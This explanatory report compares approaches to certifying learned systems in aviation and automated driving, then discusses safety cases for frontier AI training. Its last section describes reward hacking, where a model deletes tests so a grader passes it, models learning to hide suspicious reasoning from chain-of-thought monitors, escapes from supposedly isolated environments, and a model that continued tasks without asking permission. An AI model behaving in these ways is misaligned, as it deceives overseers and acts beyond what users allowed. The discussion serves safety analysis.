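The FAA has focused less on a general list of objectives and more on individual applications. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the agency favours introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low and using the experience to guide later approvals. It also distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service. When existing rules don't fit a novel feature, the agency can set special conditions for that design.

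American researchers are still looking for suitable assurance methods. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) evaluates current ways of verifying and validating learned systems, and describes uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence. It was published in June 2026 but reports on work that ended in September 2024.

The difference from Europe is how much an applicant knows at the start. EASA, too, has to judge each application separately, and both agencies could use the joint standard once it exists.

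The main argument for the European approach is that a company can read the objectives before it collects any data. That matters more for machine learning than for ordinary software, because some mistakes take a lot of work to correct late. A team that has mixed its training and test data, or failed to record where its photographs came from, may have to start again. Common objectives also help a regulator treat companies alike.

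The main argument against the process is that EASA wrote many of the objectives before anyone had shown how to meet them. LM-04 is the clearest example, because a company with a deep network could complete the paperwork with a formally correct bound of 55 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. There is also little evidence yet that the process makes systems safer. Cima and colleagues report successful trials in several aviation applications, which show that teams can follow the process but don't establish whether it catches the errors that matter.

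Working through individual applications avoids some of this, because the regulator can ask for evidence that suits the function without deciding in advance what to require of every future network. Britain's approach to nuclear software began in much the same way, as a special procedure for Sizewell B, and later became general practice.

However, a company can't easily predict what the regulator will ask for, and two companies with similar systems may face different requirements. Much of what the regulator learns may stay in confidential project files. The method also depends on the regulator's staff recognising what is new about a design, which the FAA was poorly placed to do with MCAS.

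For simple supervised systems up to level C, the European list seems the better starting point, because most of its data and testing requirements can be met now and would be expensive to add later. The American approach makes more sense for deep networks, because nobody yet knows which general objectives are worth setting for them. That approach would be more useful if the FAA published what it accepted as evidence in each case, so that the next applicant and the committee writing the standard could learn from it.

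## A helicopter weight estimator taken through the process

Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA have tried the European process on a neural network that estimates a helicopter's weight during take-off. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) reports the network's requirements, its results on two aircraft processors and one build that failed. The work is a research demonstration, and the team calls its results a starting point for certifying such a system.

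### A weight that no sensor measures

The helicopter has no sensor for its weight. Operators add up the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload, and the total is deliberately pessimistic. A more accurate figure could improve warnings about nearby terrain and help maintenance staff calculate how much longer a mechanical part will last.

The network uses 14 measurements, including speed, altitude and engine power, taken twice a second for 25 steps. It turns these 350 numbers into a single estimate of the helicopter's weight. Because it needs about 12 seconds of take-off data, it can't stop an overloaded helicopter from leaving the ground.

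The team assumed that a safety assessment had assigned the estimator level C, the highest level the draft standard covers. The right level would depend on how the helicopter used the estimate, because a wrong weight does harm slowly in a maintenance record but could do harm immediately in a terrain warning.

| Requirement | Limit | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, as a share of maximum take-off weight | Below 3% | 1.9% | Test on 2,110 recordings |
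| Variation in weight explained (R²) | Above 80% | 84.9% | Same test |
| Average error in service | Below 3.15% | Below 2%, with 99% confidence | Statistics from the same test |
| R² in service | Above 76% | Above 82.8%, with 99% confidence | Statistics from the same test |
| Effect of the smallest possible change in the inputs | Below 0.001 | Met in two number formats | Samples of inputs |
| Internal values stay within range | Always | Met | Analysis |
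| Same output as the trained network | Identical | 8 of 9 builds | Running both versions |
| Time per estimate | Below 1 millisecond | Speed was not a problem | Running on aircraft processors |

R² compares the network's squared errors with those of a rule that always predicts the average weight. That rule scores zero, even if its average error looks small because most helicopters weigh about the same.

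The 1.9 per cent error is a share of the maximum weight, most of which is the helicopter itself. The team's sample-size calculation implies that the same error is about 6 per cent of the range between empty and maximum weight.

The average error is also a poor guide to the worst case. The team tested an earlier version of the estimator in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025). Its average error was 0.053 and its largest was 0.55, apparently on a scale from 0 for empty to 1 for maximum weight. The designers had limited the largest error to 1.0, which would allow any error on that scale.

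The 2026 requirements set no limit on the largest error and treat overestimates and underestimates alike. For a terrain warning, an underestimate is presumably more dangerous, because the helicopter would climb less well than the system predicts.

### From a permitted failure rate to a target

Valot and colleagues do not derive the 3 per cent limit from a permitted failure rate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to do this for a simpler case, a system that uses a camera and a neural network to warn pilots if they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign.

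1. The safety assessment classifies a faulty warning as "minor", which allows one per 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, divides this allowance among the parts of the system. After adjustments for the length of a flight and the number of signs, the sign detector may fail in 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.
3. The detector examines 12 images during the approach and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least 6. It therefore takes at least 7 misses to overlook a sign.
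4. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of overlooking it is the sum of C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12. Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.
5. This reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai leaves some margin and requires p to be at most 0.1.

The formula gives 5 failures in 100,000 when p is 0.1, a quarter of the limit, and about 4 in 1,000 when p is 0.2, nearly 20 times the limit. Small changes in the network's accuracy therefore have large effects on the system's failure rate.

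The formula assumes that the images are independent, but images of the same sign taken moments apart are not, as with glare in the blade inspector's photographs. In the extreme case, where the network either succeeds on all 12 images or fails on all 12, a network with p at 0.1 would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that the images are related, but argues that engineers can still use the formula to set the requirement as long as nobody uses it to verify the finished system. This is reasonable only if testers also check complete approaches, because a network can meet the target for single images while the whole detector fails too often. Under the rule used for Sizewell B, testers would need about 23,000 approaches without a missed sign to show with 99 per cent confidence that the detector meets its limit.

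Pai leaves models that estimate a quantity, such as a weight, for future work. To apply the same reasoning to the helicopter, engineers would first have to decide how large an error in the weight would be dangerous and how often they could accept one. Suppose they allowed an underestimate of more than 10 per cent once in 100,000 take-offs. Even if none of the 2,110 recordings had such an error, the test could not support a claim that the error rate is below about 1 in 460. The limit on the average error is much easier to verify, but nobody has shown that meeting it makes the helicopter safe enough.

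### Where the true weights come from

The recordings come from Airbus helicopters in service around the world. *Towards Learning Assurance for In-Flight Machine Learning-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Mechouche, Fabre and Valot, 2026) covers this half of the project, including a patented method for selecting the data.

The engineers need a reference weight for each recording to train and test the network, but the helicopter can't weigh itself. The patent application that the team cites, *Method for Training at Least One Artificial Intelligence Model* (2024), describes calculating the weight from figures such as the empty weight, the fuel and the payload that a user entered. The system keeps a recording only if it passes a consistency test. One test compares the calculated weight with readings from any landing gear sensors. Another checks only that the user entered the information.

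An incorrect payload could pass the second test. If crews regularly entered payloads that were too low, the network would learn to underestimate the helicopter's weight. It would still score well because the reference weights in the test data would contain the same error, so more testing on this data could never reveal the problem.

### Counting the conditions covered

EASA wants the test data to cover the whole operational design domain, but does not prescribe how to measure that coverage when the domain has many dimensions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a method in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* and try it on VCAS, the simplified system that advises aircraft to climb or descend.

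They divide each input's range into intervals and count the combinations. They then remove combinations that they consider impossible or irrelevant, and count how many of the rest contain at least one test.

| Stage | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All intervals of all five inputs | 55,296,000 |
| After ignoring the previous advice and holding the intruder's vertical speed fixed | 192,000 |
| After removing encounters that cannot become dangerous | 76,416 |
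| Combinations that existing simulations covered | 2,001 |

Part of the last reduction comes from the limit on how fast the vertical gap can close. With the intruder flying level, the aircraft can close the gap by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. A near collision means a vertical gap of less than 100 feet, so ten seconds before the closest approach, only aircraft within about 633 feet of each other vertically are at risk.

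The existing data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2.6 per cent of the remaining combinations. This is unsurprising, since the researchers had not designed those simulations for coverage. The list of empty combinations is more useful than the percentage, because testers can turn each one into a new simulation.

Stefani and colleagues say that their reductions discard no safety-relevant combination, but two of the reductions are open to doubt. VCAS has nine networks, presumably one for each value of the previous advice. If the count of combinations ignores that value, testers could reach 100 per cent coverage without running most of the networks.

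The researchers also remove encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart. This assumes the system won't bring them back together, but Bak and Tran found cases where the ACAS Xu networks turned a drone back into an intruder's path. As with code coverage, a covered combination means only that someone ran a test there, and the advice may still have been wrong.

Direct counting would not work for the weight estimator. Even if engineers classed the average of each of the 14 measurements only as "low" or "high", there would be 16,384 combinations, and 2,110 recordings could cover at most 13 per cent of them. These combinations also leave out how the measurements change during take-off, which the network uses too.

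Mechouche and colleagues instead use functional principal component analysis, which summarises each recording by how strongly it shows a few typical patterns. They set the domain's limits on these numbers, which are few enough to monitor. However, the monitor could miss an unusual take-off if the patterns don't capture what makes it unusual.

### Keeping every value in range

The estimator is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a recording step by step and carries a memory from one step to the next. This one reads each recording both forwards and backwards. At step t, each memory value c follows the rule

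cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · c̃ₜ.

Here f is the fraction of the old memory to keep, c̃ is the new information and i is the fraction of it to add. The network calculates all three from the current measurements and its previous output.

In the original design, the new information had no upper limit. Each step feeds the next, so a value could in principle grow until it was too large for the computer's number format. The design also used exponentials, which are slow to calculate. The team replaced both parts with a *clamp*, which turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. A memory value can now grow by at most 1 per step, so after 25 steps it cannot exceed 25.

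The team calculated the other ranges with *interval bound propagation*. If a node computes 2a − 3b, and both inputs are between 0 and 1, the result must be between −3 and 2. Repeating this calculation through every layer gives limits for all the values inside the network. These limits are guaranteed to hold for every possible combination of the 350 inputs, which no test could have shown. The Ariane board asked for much the same check after flight 501.

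The analysis also has to allow for retraining. Airbus wants to update the network's weights without changing the approved program, so the team stores them in a separate data file. The program must work safely with any set of weights whose overall size is below that of the initial, untrained weights. The engineers expect the trained weights to stay within this limit and check that they do. A retrained network would still need new accuracy tests.

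Adding the clamps changed the network's answers and could have made it less accurate. The team's remedy for lost accuracy is to train the network further. The version on the aircraft processors later matched the trained network exactly, so the accuracy results are presumably for the network with clamps.

### Preserving the trained network's behaviour

Engineers who convert a trained network to run on the aircraft's computer would like to reuse its accuracy results without repeating every test. Valot and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the conversion preserves the network's behaviour if the converted network meets every accuracy limit that the trained one met.

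The team calculated how far the two networks' answers could differ before any limit was at risk. The average error is the easiest case, because it can rise by no more than the largest difference between the answers. The earlier estimator had an average error of 0.053 against a limit of 0.07, leaving a margin of 0.017. R² left the smallest margin, 0.008, so the team used that margin.

They then ran 4,288 samples through the network in several number formats.

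| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

If the answer is "no", the converted network may still be accurate, but engineers would have to test it against the reference weights because the earlier accuracy results no longer carry over automatically.

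This comparison requires only the two networks' outputs, not reference weights, so engineers could run it on as many artificial inputs as they liked. The team used the test set for simplicity, but pointed out that EASA's objective also limits this check to the test set, which may not be enough.

The margin of 0.008 holds only if the conversion errors are unrelated to the network's own errors, because the formula for R² uses the network's average bias of 0.017. If the two were correlated in the worst possible way, the average error of 0.053 would replace the bias in the formula, and the margin would shrink to about 0.003. The 16-bit floating-point version would then be borderline, while the 32-bit version would still pass easily.

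### The build that did not match

For the 2026 estimator, the team chose a stricter rule that required the two networks' answers to be identical to the last bit. They tried nine builds, combining two processors, three compilers and different number formats and settings. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose proof had held up well when tested with Csmith.

Eight builds matched the trained network on every recording in the test set. In the ninth, the compiler used an instruction that multiplies and adds in one operation, rounding once instead of twice. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds the product 5.6088 to 5.61 first, the answer is 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0088.

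The team rebuilt the program with a stricter compiler setting that disables this instruction, and it matched. The mismatch was probably harmless, because the 32-bit differences in the 2025 experiment were more than 10,000 times smaller than the permitted margin. But an exact match lets engineers reuse the accuracy results without calculating a margin, and it makes unexpected changes by a compiler easy to notice.

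Four of the matching builds used 16-bit integers. They almost certainly did not match a 32-bit network exactly, so the team presumably compared them with a 16-bit version of the trained network. That version would need its own accuracy results.

### What running the program added

The team found the mismatch by running the finished program. The written description of the network was the same for every build, so reviewing it would not have revealed what the compiler had done.

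The timing results also came only from running the program. The team measured how quickly the network ran on a 900 MHz and a 300 MHz processor, and found it fast enough to meet the one-millisecond limit. The network performs the same sequence of calculations each time, so its own running time should vary little, but other programs on the same computer can still slow it down. Certification would therefore also require a worst-case timing analysis, which the team left out.

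The team relied on design evidence instead of tests for some parts of the program. A code generator already qualified for such use produced the network's code from a formal model, so the team did not test this code against its low-level requirements. They still tested the finished program against its high-level requirements.

The evidence for the requirement on small input changes falls between the two kinds. The requirement applies to every possible input, but the team checked it only on samples from the training data, the test data and an artificial set spread across the input ranges. The results make a serious violation unlikely but do not rule one out.

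The in-service accuracy figures are also estimates from a sample. To see how much the average error could vary, the team used *bootstrapping*: they drew 2,110 errors at random from the original 2,110, with repeats allowed, calculated the average, and repeated this 10,000 times. This method shows the effect of chance in choosing the recordings, but it cannot add conditions that the recordings lack. The real uncertainty is also larger than calculated if many recordings come from the same helicopter doing the same job.

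### What certification would still need

A company seeking approval would have to carry out the safety assessment that the team assumed. It would also have to complete the parts the study didn't cover, including the crew's display and monitoring of the estimator in service.

The planned system also has a second learned component, which recognises unfamiliar inputs. It uses unsupervised learning, which the draft standard does not cover and EASA would initially allow only at level D. The estimator is level C, so engineers cannot yet get its safeguard approved at the same level.

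The results so far come from recorded data, and nearly all the accuracy evidence depends on the reference weights. Weighing a varied group of loaded helicopters just before take-off would check those weights independently, and even a few dozen weighings could show whether crews regularly enter payload weights that are too low.

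## Approval of automated driving systems

The helicopter weight estimator has run only on recorded data, but cars with learned systems already carry paying passengers. Fleets of driverless taxis in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. In June 2026, a United Nations forum voted for the first global rules on approving such vehicles. Like aviation rules, they require design evidence and test results, but they also rely heavily on evidence manufacturers collect once the vehicles are on the road.

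### A vote in June 2026

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's (UNECE) World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two versions of the same requirements on 24 June, because its members belong to two different treaties. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains how the versions differ.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
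|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Main countries affected | EU members, Japan, South Korea | United States, Canada, China |
| Legal effect | Binding on the countries that apply it | None until a country adopts it in national law |
| Who approves a vehicle | A government authority, before sale; the other countries accept its approval | Depends on the country; in Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles |

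In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's 62 members six months to object to Regulation No. 185. The regulation will count as adopted and take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the members (at least 13) object. Some news reports said the rules would apply within about a month of the vote, which doesn't fit this timetable.

The other version will take longer to have any effect. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)'s *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country should start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, or tell the forum why it can't. NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is taking comments until July 2027.

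Both versions cover systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including those that need a person ready to take over. They exclude driver assistance, such as cruise control that the driver must supervise.

### Five kinds of evidence

The manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". The regulation sets few fixed tests for this. According to the UNECE session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a chair of the drafting group said the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

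Suppose a driverless taxi's camera fogs up on cold mornings, making pedestrians hard to see. Such a fault shows why the regulation requires several kinds of evidence.

- **Audit of the safety management system.** This system is the manufacturer's organisation and procedures for safety, from design to the end of the vehicle's life. Auditors might find that when a mechanic reports a foggy lens, the report never reaches the engineers. No test of the car would reveal this.
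- **Safety case.** Someone reading the argument might notice that it assumes clear lenses and gives no evidence for this. This can reveal a hazard before anyone builds a test for it, but only if the reader thinks to question the assumption.
- **Track tests.** Testers can fog the lens on purpose and move a dummy pedestrian into the car's path, which would be too dangerous on a public road. They can repeat the test exactly, but they have to know about the hazard first.
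- **Tests on public roads.** A drive on a cold morning might reveal the fogging even if nobody had thought of it. A few weeks of driving will include few rare events, however.
- **Monitoring and reporting in service.** The seal around the lens might start to leak only after two winters. Monitoring can catch this, but by then passengers and pedestrians have already faced the risk.

Manufacturers can also use simulation to try far more situations than they could on a track. But the simulator might leave out the fogging, just as Starliner's emulator lacked the correct jet map. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible, which they can do partly by comparing simulated results with track tests. The Brake Report's *New Assessment and Testing Methodology for Vehicle Type Approval (3 of 3)* describes this use of track tests in an earlier version of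 the approach. That version also required drives on public roads to show that the manufacturer had not tuned the system to pass particular tests.

The manufacturer produces most of this evidence. In countries that approve vehicles before sale, the approval authority, or a technical service working for it, then assesses the evidence and runs its own *confirmatory tests*. Under a proposed explanation of the regulation on GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor may choose these tests based on the claims in the safety case, and test the system inside its operational design domain, at the edge of it or outside it. Testing outside the domain is useful because the car should recognise that it has left the conditions it can handle and stop safely.

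After approval, the manufacturer must promptly report critical events, such as collisions, and submit safety data every year. Each vehicle must also record data about its automated driving so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. Sandhu and colleagues add that the framework assumes the software will not learn while driving. EASA sets the same condition for aircraft. Under this condition, the system on the road is the one the assessor examined, apart from later software updates.

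### How many miles would be enough?

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculates how long automated cars would have to drive for their record alone to show that they are safe. It starts from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and assumes a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The last column applies the same assumptions to a fleet of 8,000.

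| What the company wants to show about deaths | Miles needed | 100 cars | 8,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies during the test | 275 million | 12.5 years | 57 days |
| The true rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 5 years |
| The rate is 20 per cent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 500 years | 6 years |

All three use 95 per cent confidence, and the first uses the same formula as the Sizewell B tests. The third also assumes that the company wants an 80 per cent chance of showing that its cars are safer if they really are 20 per cent safer.

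Since 2016, larger fleets have made the first figure much less of an obstacle. The last column is too optimistic, though, because taxis have to charge, wait and park. The 8,000 vehicles also belong to several companies with different software, so one company's record is only weak evidence about another's cars.

The first row also assumes that nobody dies during the test. A single death would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The death would count no matter who was to blame, because the human average also includes deaths regardless of blame. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco crashed into a group of vehicles that included an empty driverless Waymo taxi, and one person died.

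A driverless taxi company that restarted its mileage count after each software update, like a cautious tester at Sizewell B, would probably never reach 275 million miles. If it doesn't restart the count, it needs design evidence to argue that the older miles still apply to the new version.

Finally, a company can't use this method to decide whether to start deploying its cars, because it would first have to put thousands of unproven ones on public roads. Road miles can confirm or correct an earlier judgement of safety, but approval has to rest mainly on other evidence.

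### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has published the most detailed safety record of any driverless taxi company. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing Waymo's injury crash rate with that of human drivers takes far fewer miles than comparing death rates. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published one such comparison in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January of that year.

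The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires companies to file, and calculated the human crash rate from police records for the same areas. Their two most important adjustments were raising the human injury rate to allow for crashes that drivers don't report to the police, and weighting the human figures towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than the human benchmark, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The first figure is very uncertain, with a range of 39 to 99 per cent, because there were so few serious crashes. By September 2025 the company had reached 127 million miles and reported a reduction of about 90 per cent.

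Critics object that the researchers work for Waymo, although the study was peer-reviewed and outsiders can check the crash reports. They also object that the human benchmark includes drunk drivers and cars without modern safety equipment, so it does not represent the "competent and careful" driver in the UN regulation. The adjustment for unreported crashes is an estimate, and a smaller adjustment would reduce Waymo's advantage. The study also left out motorways, so it cannot support claims about high-speed driving.

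An insurance study avoids some of these problems because claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. But Waymo was involved in this study too, and liability claims cover only crashes for which someone holds the insured vehicle responsible.

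None of the objections seems large enough to account for such a large difference in injury crashes. Even if the right human benchmark were half as high, the 85 per cent reduction would still be 70 per cent. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the average American rate, 127 million miles would lead to about 1.4 deaths, so a fleet with that rate would have had a 25 per cent chance of no deaths.

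### The stopped school buses

American states generally require drivers to stop when a school bus is stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a bus that was letting children off. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle that hid the lights and the stop sign.

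NHTSA opened an investigation in October, reasoning that the fleet had driven so many miles that similar incidents had probably happened before. It was right. In November, the school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo that its buses had recorded 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, several of them after Waymo changed the software to correct the problem. The district asked the company to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo declined.

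In December, Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA for 3,067 vehicles. A recall for a software fault means sending out a new version, which Waymo said it had finished doing by 17 November. But the Austin district continued to report violations. In January 2026, the NTSB, which had also examined the 737 MAX, opened its own investigation into the Austin incidents.

Waymo reported no injuries from these incidents, so none of them counted in the injury comparisons. The company could truthfully report far fewer injury crashes than human drivers while its cars were breaking a law meant to protect children. The 19 incidents don't give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

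The fault was also easy to foresee. Anyone writing a safety case for an American city would presumably list stopped school buses, and a tester could park one on a track. Real encounters are harder to cover because they vary so much. A car may meet the bus from a side street, behind a lorry or just as the bus's lights change. Suppose a car wrongly passes the bus in 1 encounter out of 50. Twenty track tests would have only about a 33 per cent chance of revealing the fault, and a 95 per cent chance would require about 150 varied tests.

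Monitoring in service caught the fault, but much of the crucial evidence came from a bystander and from cameras on the buses. This matters for the UN regulation, which relies largely on manufacturers to monitor their own vehicles. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and driving outside the operational design domain among the events that manufacturers must report. A car that smoothly passes a stopped bus might not trigger any of these reports. If the software doesn't detect that the bus is letting children off, nothing would prompt it to record a mistake.

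Regulators hope to find problems earlier with *leading indicators*, measurements that give a warning before anyone gets hurt. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on two of them to the UNECE group that works on the regulation. The research used a large set of driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It scored how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832 (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

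These indicators could help with the problem that Kalra and Paddock identified, because near misses are much more common than deaths. But they would probably have missed the school bus violations, because a car that passes a bus at low speed, with no child yet in the road, can have plenty of space around it and no collision imminent. Regulators would need another indicator for breaches of traffic law, preferably based partly on data from outside the company.

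### The manufacturer's argument or an outsider's tests?

Under the UN regulation, approval depends mainly on the manufacturer's own argument that its system is safe, backed by an audit and some outside tests. An outside body could instead set and run a demanding driving test and approve only the cars that pass.

One reason to rely on the manufacturer's argument is that driving is complex. The European Union's existing law on fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, states that because these systems are so complex, the manufacturer's documentation has to supplement the performance requirements and tests. Engineers who built the system also know its weak points better than a visiting tester does. And if a company knows the test in advance, it can train its system on those situations, so a pass is little evidence of how the system will handle others.

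UL 4600 is an American standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, first published by the safety organisation UL in 2020. It requires a safety case and includes long lists of hazards and mistakes that the manufacturer must consider in it, but it sets no pass mark for driving and prescribes no particular road test. The lists help companies consider hazards they might not have thought of themselves. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment of the safety case, so that the manufacturer is not the only one judging it.

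Supporters of outside tests can point to the 737 MAX, where Boeing knew its aircraft well but still made wrong assumptions about pilots. A car company has the same financial interest in a favourable conclusion. A tester can watch how the car responds to a parked school bus instead of relying, as an assessor reading a safety case does, on the evidence that the company chose to include.

Outside tests also make companies easier to compare. Manufacturers may apply the regulation's "competent and careful human driver" standard differently, according to a British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). One might compare its car with a model of a reference driver, and another with a list of good driving behaviour. Two cars could then meet the standard without being equally safe.

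In a September 2026 paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, British officials identify requirements in the regulation with no specific assessment, and assessments that correspond to no requirement. China plans to add more detailed technical requirements in mandatory national standards, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, supports the new rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls them a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

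Newer designs make the manufacturer's argument harder to check. Some companies are developing *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive. Japan told the UNECE group in October 2026 that such systems may cost less and adapt better to unusual traffic, but that it is hard to see how they reach a decision, to reproduce a failure or to find its cause. With separate components, a reviewer can investigate whether the car failed to detect a bus or detected it and responded wrongly. If nobody can tell, the safety case has to depend more on tests.

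Another proposal, from British officials, is to approve an automated driving system as a separate unit, so that a supplier could sell it for several types of vehicle without a full assessment each time. This could weaken the link between the evidence and the vehicle. Ariane 5's reused inertial unit is an example of the risk in moving a component to a new vehicle. The proposal partly addresses that risk by keeping validation in the actual vehicle. The officials acknowledge that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

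Outside tests and safety cases suit different claims. Outside tests should count for more when the claim concerns a specific duty known in advance, such as stopping for a school bus, because a failure is easy to recognise and the company's explanation adds little. The tester would need to run hundreds of variations that the company has not seen, mostly in simulation, with enough track tests to check that the simulator is realistic. No outside body can run enough tests before approval to show that a car will rarely kill anyone, so for that claim the authority has to rely more on the safety case and keep checking it against data from the road.

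## Safety cases for frontier AI models

A driverless car has a single job, but *frontier AI models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Nobody can list in advance everything people will ask of them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why such a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and suggested safety cases as one way to do this. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made this a goal for its training.

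### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

The guidelines concern reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program called a *grader* scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. During training, models already run commands and use software tools on real computers, so a safety argument made just before release would come too late. An unfinished overspeed program, by contrast, can do little harm on a test rig.

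OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

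Safeguards for frontier AI models include design assurance, testing and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main ones, and blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* outlines the rest.

| Kind of evidence | Examples from the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Design assurance | Automated and manual review of training tasks; graders that penalise cheating; recorded dissents; approval by the research lead, Head of Safety and Chief Scientist |
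| Testing | Worst-case stress tests of the model; attacks on its training environment to find gaps; checks on whether the model recognises tests |
| Monitoring | Live monitoring that can pause a run and alert someone on call; records that nobody can alter afterwards |
| Incident investigation | Analysis of root causes; public disclosure |

A model asked to repair a program until it passes a set of tests might delete the tests instead. If the grader checks only for failed tests, it gives full marks, and training makes the model more likely to cheat again. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. A task reviewer might notice the loophole beforehand, a better grader would penalise the deletion, and a monitor might catch the attempt.

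Many models write out their reasoning step by step in a *chain of thought*, which monitors check for signs of trouble. OpenAI wants to keep this text hidden from automated graders, because a model penalised for suspicious reasoning could learn to leave the suspicious part out and still cheat.

A list of safeguards still needs an argument connecting it to a claim. For a training run, the top claim might be that continuing for another week will not seriously harm anyone outside the company. Three claims could support it: the model won't attempt anything harmful, its environment will contain any attempt, and a monitor will catch whatever gets out. If each claim failed once in a hundred runs, independently of the others, all three would fail together once in a million runs.

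Nobody has measured those rates, and it is doubtful that containment and monitoring fail independently, because a model capable enough to find a gap in its environment may also be good at hiding its reasoning from a monitor. Containment can't be assumed either, since in 2026 test environments that developers believed were isolated turned out not to be.

The guidelines cover training but not release, and OpenAI is still working on a framework to codify them. The company has called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Until such definitions exist, two developers could follow the same list and disagree about when they had enough evidence to continue. DO-178C prevents much of this disagreement for aircraft software by fixing the objectives for each level in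 advance.

Mowshowitz would like to see full compliance, but he thinks even that would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also wants developers to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right, for the same reason that road regulators want to track near misses.

OpenAI has since gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before release.

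### What does not carry over from aviation

Under Europe's assurance process for machine learning in aircraft, developers of a camera that finds runways write requirements for it and state the range of light and weather in which it will operate. A developer of a general-purpose model could write the requirement "do what the user wants without harming anyone", but a tester cannot use that sentence to work out the right response to every request.

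The software engineering researcher Mary Shaw (2026) explains in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that much of what people need from software is tacit. Clients leave out expectations that seem too obvious to mention, and experts can't always put what they know into words. If a manager asks a model to free space on a server, deleting the only backups would satisfy the request, though any experienced engineer would ask first. OpenAI found a related fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that continued tasks without asking the user's permission. The company cancelled the model's release in September 2026, partly for this reason.

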